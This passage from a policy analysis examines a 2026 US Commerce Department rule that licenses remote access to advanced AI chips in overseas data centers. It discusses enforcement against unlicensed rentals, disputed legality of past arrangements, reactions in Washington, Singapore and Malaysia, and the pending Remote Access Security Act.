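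This is better information than BIS gets from most stages of the supply chain because it links particular chips to the companies using them. BIS could also make a license conditional on regular usage reports or limits on further renting. Case-by-case review gives operators some reason to apply, because they may get a license, whereas under a presumption of denial they would expect to lose the customer.

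The resulting records would cover only a narrow group. If the same Malaysian site rented 20,000 H100s to an American developer, this control would not require anyone to tell BIS about that developer or its models. An operator that rented 700 H100s to each of several Chinese companies at unconnected sites would also have no reason to apply for a license. BIS would rely mostly on the customer's account of what it was computing, passed on by an operator that wanted the sale.

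### Operators that never apply

Inspections designed to catch smuggling won't reveal an unlicensed rental. If an operator in Johor rents its servers to a Chinese company over the internet, every machine is still in the right building with the right serial number. The servers would also pass a location check based on signal delay. An officer would have to examine contracts, invoices and account logs, then find out who owns the customers.

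BIS could start with suppliers. If Nvidia has sold a small operator 6,000 chips, BIS can ask who the operator's main customer is and compare the answer with its other filings. Former employees, competitors and banks may also come forward. The Megaspeed case suggests public records can help, because Bloomberg found the agreement with Apex, the prepayment and the start of the chip imports in company registers and customs data.

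But Apex was openly an Alibaba subsidiary. A front company with a local director might have had no visible link to Alibaba, and a smaller order might not have attracted attention. BIS had only 25 enforcement officials overseas in July 2026, so it can't review the accounts of every neocloud in Southeast Asia. It would do better to concentrate on operators that have bought many chips but have no obvious customers for them.

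An operator deciding whether to hide a rental would also have to consider that it might lose future supplies. An operator with a well-known brand and a large expansion plan would probably do better to apply for a license. But one that serves a single Chinese customer could lose its business even with a license if BIS attached strict conditions.

### Chips already in use

BIS and some lawyers disagree about whether earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster says that in the new rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about past AI data-center deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access.

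The older rules leave room for an argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) dates the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China to November 17, 2023. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* says the original requirement applied when a supplier knew that an item was "destined for" such a company.

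Suppose a Singaporean operator bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 solely to rent them to Alibaba. BIS could argue that the chips were destined for Alibaba. The operator could reply that it was itself the destination, because it owned the chips and kept them in its own building. It could add that BIS had twice said that supplying computing power wasn't subject to the EAR. The operator's argument seems at least reasonable, particularly because BIS decided in 2026 that it needed a new rule for remote access.

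BIS's permission in May to keep using existing chips doesn't settle the dispute, because it covered only "bona fide" operators that otherwise complied with the EAR, and only "until further notice." The dispute could now discourage applications under the new rule, since an operator that applies for a license by February has to describe the service it already provides and might fear giving BIS evidence of an earlier violation. BIS could reduce that fear by promising not to penalize past rentals that operators disclose in full, but it would then give up penalties against some companies that may have known they were breaking the law.

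### Responses in Washington and Asia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without first asking for public comments, so companies had only a few days between its release and the date it took effect. BIS also, unusually, distanced itself from the drafting. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and drafted the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to interpret and enforce the rule.

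John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries that now need licenses, and questions whether more licensing would achieve more than better enforcement of the existing rules. That question is fair for Megaspeed, since sending chips to China was already illegal, but less so for lawful rentals, which better enforcement could not have stopped.

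The debate has mostly concerned costs to business and rivalry with China, the two subjects in the subtitle of *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Overseeing AI developers in general has received little attention, understandably, since the rule's stated purpose is to keep computing power from companies in countries of concern.

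Asian governments have reacted cautiously. Singapore was reviewing the controls in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia went further after the Megaspeed listings, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), and advised data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The advisory isn't a ban, but it comes from the government that licenses and supplies these data centers, and it covers services that a US listing does not automatically prohibit. Malaysia also has a strong interest in showing it doesn't tolerate evasion, because BIS has threatened to penalize countries that do.

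### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a more direct power. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that Commerce could regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items as well as the items' export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

That power would let BIS require a license for the rental itself. The rule could cover chips delivered years ago, because BIS would no longer have to wait for an operator to buy more chips or change how it used them. It could also cover a Chinese company renting H100s in Texas, which section 744.24 does not. BIS would still have to identify the customer, and the bill would not give it authority over an American developer renting from an American cloud provider.
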